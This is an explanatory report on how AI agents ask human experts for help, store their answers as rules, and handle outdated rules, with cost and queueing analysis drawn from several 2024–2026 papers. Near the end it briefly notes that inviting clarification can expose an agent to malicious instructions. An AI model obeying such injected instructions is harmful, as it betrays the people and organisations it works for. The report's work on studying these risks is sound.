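*H*(*A*) is the entropy of the actions, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of runs that chose each action. It is zero if all runs chose the same action and grows as the runs spread more evenly across actions. *H*(*A* | *O*) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know how each run ended. Both are in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

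Suppose eight runs reach the same point, and six choose one action while two choose another. Then *H*(*A*) = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or 0.811 bits. The score depends on what happens afterwards:

| How the runs end | *H*(*A* \| *O*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The two actions never lead to the same outcome | 0 | 0.811 |
| Four of the six end in X; the other two, and both runs with the second action, end in Y | 0.5 | 0.311 |
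| All eight end in the same outcome | 0.811 | 0 |

If different actions never lead to the same outcome, the decision may well have made the difference. If all eight runs end the same way, the choice didn't matter, and an expert would waste time commenting on it. A program that measured only how much the actions varied across runs would give both decisions the same score.

The calculation doesn't require knowing which outcome is correct. If six runs produce one wrong result and two produce a different wrong one, the score is still 0.811. A score based on success would be zero because every run failed. This matters for knowledge gaps, where an agent may never succeed. In the crafting game, 20 of the 49 selected decisions came from tasks the agent had failed all eight times.

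But the method works only when the runs disagree. It considers an action only if at least two of the eight runs chose it, and an action that the agent takes 10% of the time qualifies only 19% of the time. If all eight runs make the same mistake, the method has no alternative action to compare. For example, if an agent always tries to mine stone with its bare hands, the method would never send that decision to the expert, even though one sentence of advice would correct it.

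The score mattered less than the idea suggests. Liu and colleagues compared it with choosing decisions at random, by disagreement alone or by success, and all four methods produced average gains of between 6.6 and 7.6 points from one round. They explain the similar results by arguing that one kind of mistake often dominates a benchmark, so almost any selection of failures reveals it to the expert. An organisation that wants to collect rules from its experts could probably start with a simple sample of its agents' disagreements.

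Which decision the expert corrected mattered more when the expert was helping with a single task live, with no other examples to make up for a poor choice. In one comparison on customer-service tasks, both methods sent the expert the same 138 cases. Correcting the decision with the highest mutual information rescued 24 of them, while correcting the point of greatest disagreement rescued 14.

### How much the rules helped

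Liu and colleagues tested four small or medium-sized models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on database queries, the crafting game, command-line scripts and customer service for a shop. Claude Opus 4.6 stood in for the expert throughout. The test tasks differed from the practice tasks, so a rule had to work on problems the expert had not seen.

Success rose in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 11.7 points on average. That average uses the best of ten rounds for each combination. In each new round, the expert revised the rule after seeing fresh runs. The average gain was 8.3 points after one round and, based on the published scores, 8.5 after all ten. Later rounds clearly helped in some cases, but most of the difference between 8.3 and 11.7 comes from picking the best round afterward, which a developer could do only with a separate set of test tasks.

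The comparison also gives the aided agent a second attempt, because the system offers the rule only after the agent has failed without it. Liu and colleagues argue that a plain retry would usually repeat the same failure, because the agent was set to choose its most probable output each time. A separate experiment included a stronger alternative, retries that encourage the agent to reconsider. The table averages that experiment's results over the same 16 combinations.

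| Help | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4% |
| Up to ten retries in which the agent reflects on its failures | 50.4% |
| Live correction from the expert on selected tasks, up to three retries | 56.3% |
| The same, plus the stored rule | 61.4% |

Retrying alone added 21 points, which means many of these failures were slips. An expert's correction added more with fewer retries, and the stored rule added about five points on top of the live correction. At least on these tasks, the expert was still needed after an answer was stored, because the rule covered common mistakes but not unusual ones.

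The expert's quality mattered here too. When the somewhat weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rule, the average gain on tasks where the agent used it fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points. In one case, Sonnet recommended a mistake in its rule despite a warning against it in the evidence. Liu and colleagues did not test rules written by people. A person could read 27,000 characters in well under an hour, but might not find the common pattern in 49 fragments of an agent's work as easily as a language model does.

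### Keeping a rule away from the wrong task

A correct rule can still cause failures when an agent applies it to a task that doesn't need it. When Liu and colleagues gave agents the rule on every database task, it turned 32 to 36 successes into failures. ReasoningBank, another method that adds stored lessons to every task, cut one small model's success rate on these tasks from 47.6% to 30.0%.

SynAct prevents this with an "error gate". If the first attempt fails, the agent's own model uses the log to check whether the failure matches the antipattern. The agent receives the rule and tries again only if the model finds a match. The gate can't turn a success into a failure, because an agent that succeeds the first time never receives the rule.

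The gate accounts for much of SynAct's advantage over earlier methods. When Liu and colleagues put two other methods' stored lessons behind the same gate, the gains were 4.6 and 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for SynAct's rules. A company with stored lessons might therefore improve its results by controlling when agents read them, before asking experts for new ones.

However, this protection depends on knowing that the first attempt failed. In work without automatic tests, the agent would have to decide in advance whether a rule applies, and would lose the guarantee. On database tasks, the gate also fired on only 22% of the failures that a stronger model matched to the antipattern. On the other benchmarks it caught all such failures, but many of the retries it allowed still failed.

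### When help becomes pre-loaded knowledge

Saving an expert's answer makes it available to the next agent before the task begins. HILA's second loop turns on-demand help into pre-loaded knowledge in the strict sense, by changing the weights. A SynAct rule stays outside the weights and works much like a skill file. In both cases, asking shows what agents should have known in advance. This weakens the contrast between on-demand help and built-in knowledge, because a system that asks well and keeps the answers will gradually need to ask less, provided its tasks resemble one another.

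The main question is how closely later tasks must resemble one another for one answer to serve them all, and the results of Tablan and colleagues' experiment are discouraging for one kind of work. The researchers all work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. Their agent served simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted all 97 tasks once, then all of them again, up to four times. After each failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for later use in the form "when this happens, do that".

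Between the first pass and the fourth, the number of tasks solved rose from 9 to 23 with Mistral Large and from 26 to 48 with Claude Sonnet 5. Agents without the memory didn't improve. The corrections therefore helped when the same task came back, even though the simulated customer worded the conversation differently each time.

In the first pass, the rules helped little with other tasks. By the end of the pass, the memory held rules from nearly all the earlier tasks, but Mistral solved only 9 tasks, compared with 6 without a memory, and Sonnet solved 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues consider these differences too small to count and suggest that each banking task depends on its own decisive rule. SynAct's rules did carry over to new tasks, but they gave general advice about how to work. An expert's answer about one unusual account type may be more valuable than such advice when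 it applies, but useless for other tasks.

Agents could still fail a task they had seen before. On its fourth pass, Mistral failed 74 of the 97 tasks, although it had received the correct actions after each earlier failure. To use them, it had to search its memory, recognise that the rule fitted the customer, and carry it out. When Mistral solved a task, it solved it again on the next pass 65% of the time, compared with 83% for Sonnet.

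An advantage of written rules over weights is that a different model can use them. With the rules Sonnet had collected, Mistral's average success rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, well above the 17.0% it averaged while building its own collection. Mistral's rules also raised Sonnet's average from 24.8% to 31.4%. A company that keeps its experts' answers as text can therefore change models without asking the experts everything again.

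### Answers that misfire

An answer often leaves out the conditions under which it holds, because the expert had one case in mind. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*. An agent asks Kate which drink she prefers, and she says Coke. The next day the agent brings her Coke again, but she is sleepy, and when she is sleepy she prefers tea. The agent corrects its record and later brings her tea when she is sleepy, but by then she has switched to coffee.

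In both cases the agent had no reason to ask, since its memory already contained an answer. It had been unsure enough to ask the expert before it stored her answer, but afterwards it was confidently wrong. Keeping answers can therefore remove the uncertainty that makes an agent ask for help. A better sense of its own uncertainty wouldn't solve the problem, because its records contain no sign that anything has changed.

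Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for a person whose preferences change at most *K* times over *T* tasks and an agent that is never unsure what its memory implies. If the agent never receives feedback after acting, it can keep using an outdated preference indefinitely, so its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T*. If somebody corrects it after the first mistake following each change, it makes at most about *K* mistakes. A client who changes the definition of a "quick pit stop" twice in a hundred reports would then get about two wrong reports.

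The proof assumes that the person notices the mistake and says so at once. Kate can see that she has the wrong drink, but a client who receives a plausible count of pit stops may not notice that the agent used last season's threshold. The errors then continue as they would without feedback.

### Rules that go out of date

Agents could also check a stored rule before relying on it, but they tend to check the wrong things. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six stored notes about a business, each linked to its source record, and let them look up two of the records. One note said that a discount had lost customers and should never be used again. A newer record had withdrawn this warning, which an agent would see if it looked up that note.

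Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the withdrawn warning in 116 of 150 trials. They looked up the note in only about a fifth of cases, compared with about two-thirds when the same note contained no warning. The models apparently treat a firm prohibition as settled, which is unfortunate because firm rules are what an organisation is most likely to record from its experts.

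The models almost always used the newer record once they saw it. When Nakayashiki replaced one of their two choices with the right record, they made the decision that fitted it in 145 of 150 trials, compared with 34 before. That replacement required knowing in advance which note was out of date, but a general instruction to check notes that rule out an option under consideration worked just as well in a similar test. Adding the date of the latest record to each note made little difference. The scenario is artificial and doesn't show how often real rules go out of date, but the instruction is only one sentence long and easy to try.

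Sometimes a change elsewhere makes a rule outdated, but no record withdraws it. If a client moves to a racing series that allows refuelling, its pit stops will be longer and the old threshold for a quick stop will no longer make sense, even if nobody mentions the threshold. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday situations in which new information conflicts with something in memory. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions and struggled to recognise when one change made related memories invalid.

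Regular checks can catch some of these cases. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested agents that stored shortcuts for answering questions from a database whose facts changed during the test. The system checked a random 10% of answers. Simple counting rules for dropping bad shortcuts left about half of the outdated ones in use at the end. A statistical rule that compared how likely the check results were if a shortcut was outdated versus still valid removed outdated shortcuts about 60 times sooner.

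A written rule that fails such a check is easy to delete, but an answer in the weights has no separate entry to remove. The developer would have to retrain the model and check that the old answer is gone. Expert knowledge is also harder to check than this database, which always contained the current facts. Somebody usually has to ask the expert again to find out whether a rule about a medical procedure or a client's wishes still holds.

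## How often must an agent ask, and what does it cost?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have proved that an agent that learns from an expert's answers can do almost as well as the expert while asking about a shrinking share of situations. But long-tail tasks only partly meet the proof's assumptions, and the share can shrink extremely slowly. The time an expert spends answering may also be the smaller part of the cost. In one setting of a test where several agents shared one person, the cost of the agents' work tripled when that person was available a quarter of the time instead of always.

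### Learning from a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces *T* situations in sequence. In each, it can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Some actions may cause a catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. Most learning algorithms try everything and keep what works, which is unacceptable if a single trial can kill a patient.

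Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor. Let *μₜ*(*a*) be the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened before. If the mentor would choose *mₜ* and the agent chooses *aₜ*, then:

Regret = *μ*₁(*m*₁) × … × *μ*_T(*m*_T) − *μ*₁(*a*₁) × … × *μ*_T(*a*_T)

Each product is the chance of getting through all *T* steps safely. Suppose the mentor has a 99.99% chance of acting safely at each of 1,000 steps, and the agent has a 99.9% chance. The mentor then has a 90.5% chance of getting through all 1,000 steps safely and the agent has a 36.8% chance, so a difference of 0.09 percentage points per step leads to a regret of about 0.54.

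Plaut and colleagues want regret to approach zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows. They also want the number of questions to be "sublinear", meaning it grows more slowly than *T*. For example, an agent that asked √*T* questions would ask 1,000 in a million steps (0.1% of steps) and 10,000 in a hundred million (0.01%).

Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and picks the right action in each section independently, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the rest. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent that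 makes about 450,000 wrong guesses in a million steps has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When an agent can become self-sufficient

The second theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, belongs to a family of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family contains every possible combination of yes-or-no choices. For example, the family of rules that count a pit stop as quick if it is shorter than some threshold has VC dimension 1, because a threshold can classify any one stop either way but cannot make a three-second stop quick and a two-second stop slow. The theorem holds if either the VC dimension is finite and no small group of situations is disproportionately likely, or a stricter measure, the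 Littlestone dimension, is finite.

Both theorems also assume "local generalization", the ability to transfer an answer between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

The agent in the second theorem keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It uses the heavier policies to choose an action, then asks for help if it hasn't seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation. It also asks at random from time to time, because it learns only from answers. The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as *T* grows. Total regret can fall over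 a longer run because the agent knows *T* beforehand and, when *T* is larger, applies a stricter standard of similarity and asks more questions in total.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in a world where one action can permanently change what is possible afterwards. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same position and each faces the consequences of its own actions. An agent that gets stuck therefore falls further behind the mentor at every later step, as the Minecraft agent may have done when it asked for help too late.

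The proof splits this regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor would and the loss from choosing worse actions once there. An agent that avoids catastrophe well enough keeps both small. If *n* numbers describe a situation, regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Both are sublinear because the exponent is always below 1, but it approaches 1 as *n* grows.

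With the settings used in the proof, the decline can be slow. The agent asks at random with probability *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) at every step, even a familiar one. The table gives values for a run of a million steps.

| Numbers that describe a situation (*n*) | Steps with a random question | Increase in *T* needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
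| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

The agent also asks about unfamiliar situations. Ten numbers could hardly describe a legal case, so an agent that followed this algorithm on real work might ask nearly all the time.

The algorithm starts with no knowledge, though, while a language model starts with a great deal. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of examples could improve the bounds significantly, and they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. Their theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient in a dangerous and unfamiliar world, but it is a poor way to estimate how many questions a particular agent will need to ask.

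### Do long-tail tasks meet the assumptions?

The learnability assumption fits rules and strategies better than isolated facts. An agent that learns how to find one ore in Minecraft has learned something about finding others. But knowing when one museum was founded doesn't help it work out when another was, so a long list of such facts resembles the independent sections in the impossibility proof. The simulated bank customers in the previous section may be a similar case, since each task seemed to depend on its own decisive rule. Private information lies in between. One client's threshold for a quick pit stop is easy to learn, but a hundred clients with unrelated thresholds raise the VC dimension to 100, and each new client raises it further.

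Transfer between similar situations depends on what counts as similar. Plaut and colleagues use the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would have to place the two spots far apart. Likewise, two requests for a count of pit stops may be worded identically but come from clients with different thresholds, so the description has to include the client.

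The agent doesn't need to construct this description itself, but it does need a perfect measure of how far its current situation is from any it has asked about. Nobody has built such a measure. This condition may be the hardest to meet for long-tail tasks, because a request that requires expertise the agent lacks often looks ordinary.

Finally, the mentor must always be available and follow a fixed policy. A client who changes their mind breaks the second condition. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. That guarantee doesn't help an agent that is already more accurate than its expert, as Microsoft's diagnostic system is on hard cases. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a dangerous application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

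Two newer papers require less of the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that an idealised agent, which no computer could run exactly, has sublinear regret relative to the best of several mentors. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a system that learns how to correct each expert's answers while learning which answers are worth requesting. Its guarantee assumes that the best correction for each expert follows one fixed pattern, which is plausible for a doctor who always overestimates a risk but not for one who makes unpredictable mistakes.

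In one respect, the theorems understate how useful real experts can be, because they assume a mentor who only demonstrates one action at a time. A person can state a rule that covers thousands of situations, such as "you can mine stone only with a pickaxe."

### An illustration of how questions add up

A simple calculation shows how the number of questions might grow if the agent could recognise every new type of task and needed one question for each. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that task types follow a Zipf law with exponent 1.5, so that the *k*th most common type turns up with probability:

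*pₖ* = *k*^(−1.5) / 2.612

Dividing by 2.612, the sum of *k*^(−1.5) over all *k*, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most common type accounts for 38% of tasks, the tenth for 1.2% and the hundredth for 0.04%.

A type appears at least once in *T* tasks with probability 1 − (1 − *pₖ*)^*T*, which is close to 1 − e^(−*Tpₖ*) when *pₖ* is small. The expected number of questions is the sum of these probabilities over all types. Replacing the sum with an integral gives:

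*N*(*T*) ≈ Γ(1/3) × (*T*/2.612)^(2/3) ≈ 2.679 × (*T*/2.612)^(2/3)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For 1,000 tasks, (1,000/2.612)^(2/3) is about 52.7, so *N* is about 141. For a million tasks, *N* is 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times as large, or about 14,100. The agent asks on about 14% of the first 1,000 tasks and about 1.4% of the first million.

An agent that cannot reuse answers must ask a question for every task, or 1,000 questions in the first case and a million in the second. Reuse cuts the expert's work by a factor of 7 in the short run and 71 in the long run. The table shows how much this reduction depends on the exponent. A lower exponent means a longer tail, with more of the work in rare types.

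| Exponent | Questions in 1,000 tasks | Questions in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 1,380 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 14,100 |
| 1.1 | 656 | 350,000 |
| Any, without reuse | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With an exponent of 1.1, the agent still asks for help on about a third of one million tasks. An organisation could estimate its own exponent from past requests before deciding how many experts it needs.

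The agent also has to ask more questions when stored answers sometimes fail. Suppose the exponent is 1.5, but a stored answer fails on 10% of repeat tasks, perhaps because it is out of date, and the agent has to ask again. It then needs about 227 questions for 1,000 tasks and 113,000 for a million. Most of the questions in the million-task run concern types the agent has met before, and the total again grows almost in proportion to the number of tasks. In a long run, keeping stored answers correct can therefore save more questions than meeting fewer new types.

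### When written guidance pays for itself

Players in the Minecraft experiment spent an average of 79.4 seconds per hard task with the larger questioning module. If an expert could instead spend 20 hours (72,000 seconds) writing guidance that removed the need to ask, the time saved would exceed the writing time after about 907 such tasks (72,000/79.4).

More generally, guidance that takes *W* seconds to write breaks even after *W*/(*hr* − *u*) tasks, where *h* is the expert's time per task with live help, *r* is the share of that time the guidance saves, and *u* is the expert's time per task spent keeping the guidance up to date. If the guidance removes only half of the requests and needs no upkeep, it breaks even after about 1,814 tasks. If *u* is larger than *hr*, the guidance never breaks even.

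This comparison assumes that the agent discards live answers after use. If it saves them, and a player spends 79.4 seconds just once on each new type, live help doesn't take 20 hours until the agent has met 907 types. Under the Zipf law with exponent 1.5, that takes about 16,300 tasks. Writing everything down in advance is then much harder to justify, because the author has to spend time on types that may never appear.

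The 79.4 seconds also exclude the time an expert needs to return to interrupted work, because Wang and colleagues timed only the reading and answering. If each hard task caused one interruption that took another five minutes to recover from, the expert would lose 379.4 seconds per task, and the guidance would break even after only 190 tasks.

### Waiting for an answer

The 79.4 seconds also exclude the time the agent waits for somebody to start reading its request. If the player had taken half an hour to notice the request, a hard task would have taken about 51 minutes instead of 21, but the player's effort would have been the same.

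Software can make waiting less disruptive. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) explains that a version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent pause for human approval without keeping a server connection open. An agent can also do useful work while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which may be in existing records.

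In the running example, an agent buying supplies doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. If it has nothing else to do, it may be best to search past orders first and ask only if that fails. If it still has prices to calculate, it may be best to ask at once and calculate while it waits. With one set of costs and a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, this change raises the manager's chance of having to answer from 50% to 75%. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily making worse use of its manager's time.

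The order in which the person answers questions also matters. In one of the paper's examples, question A is urgent and probably has an answer in the records, while question B probably has none there. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third question arrives that only the person can answer, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which frees the person for the third question. No score computed for each question separately can produce both orders.

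Wang, Liu and Wang also ran a test in which language-model agents carried out such purchases, four at a time, with a scripted person answering their questions. The cost combined delays, searches and the person's time. Under the best policy tested, cutting the person's availability from 100% to 25% raised the average cost from 12.6 to 31.5 when searches added little to the cost, and from 13.4 to 40.3 when they added a lot. The best policy lowered the average cost by at most 11% compared with one that ignored how the agents' questions delayed one another. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and results varied widely, but an organisation would probably gain more by making its expert easier to reach than by refining the order of questions.

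### When specialists are scarce

When one person answers many agents, a queue soon forms. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) divides the cost of passing a case to a person into a fixed fee and a delay cost, and each extra waiting case adds at least as much delay cost as the one before. Comparing a question's benefit with its cost can therefore give different answers as the queue changes during the day.

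Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the effect of the queue. If an expert finishes a case in any given period with probability *μ*, and each waiting case costs *c* per period, the expected cost of clearing *b* cases is:

*D*(*b*) = *c* × *b*(*b* + 1) / (2*μ*)

Adding the *b*th case therefore raises the cost by *cb*/*μ*. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 100, the expert charges 5 per case, *c* is 1 and *μ* is 0.5. With an empty queue, asking costs 5 + 2 = 7, so a system should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 7%. With nine cases already waiting, asking costs 5 + 20 = 25, and the threshold rises to 25%. This simple version ignores later arrivals, which would raise the cost of asking further.

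The system also has to estimate its own accuracy, but it gets feedback only on cases it sends to an expert. If its early estimate is too high, it stops asking and never corrects the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy that fits the evidence so far, which makes it ask more at first. They prove that its regret, measured against the best possible policy for the same model and queue, can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of cases. But even that policy may go on asking forever, because the feedback improves only the accuracy estimate, not the model's knowledge of the subject. The proof also assumes that experts are always right.

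If no expert is available, an agent can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies this option because mentors may be too costly or impractical for many agents. Its agent acts only in situations close enough to ones where its existing policy works well. The paper also proves that if every situation is too far from those, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, since any experiment might be disastrous. Long-tail tasks are often unfamiliar, so a cautious agent without an expert would leave many of them undone.

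### Price, confidentiality and security

Human time costs far more than an agent's. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. If answering one question took a tenth of the work of a full task, at a proportional price, it would cost $2.48, more than the agent's whole run with either model. These figures are for ordinary workers and 2025 models, and a medical or legal specialist would probably charge more. An agent that needs frequent help could therefore lose much of its price advantage, though an agent that never asks might still need a person to check its work.

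Agents can already buy expert help. Toloka's *Human in the loop for AI agents* describes a service that connects agents to paid experts, and Humwork offers another.

Much of what agents ask for, however, could not come from an outside specialist. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), request missing credentials or access (12%), and get approval (11%). A need for specialist knowledge was not among the five most common reasons. The data come from a single product, used mostly for software, and an agent may not ask for expertise it doesn't know it lacks. Still, a company that wants its agents to wait less should probably look to the people who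 assign the work before bringing in outside specialists.

Requests for passwords and access also show why the choice of expert matters. An agent that sends an outside specialist its full log may reveal a client's plans or a patient's history. A short question reveals less, but the specialist may need the omitted details to give good advice. Inviting clarification can also expose an agent to malicious instructions, according to *ASPI* (2026). An organisation can reduce both risks by using its own staff, but it will have fewer experts to ask and longer waits. Written guidance does not require its author to see the individual case, an advantage that the break-even calculation leaves out.
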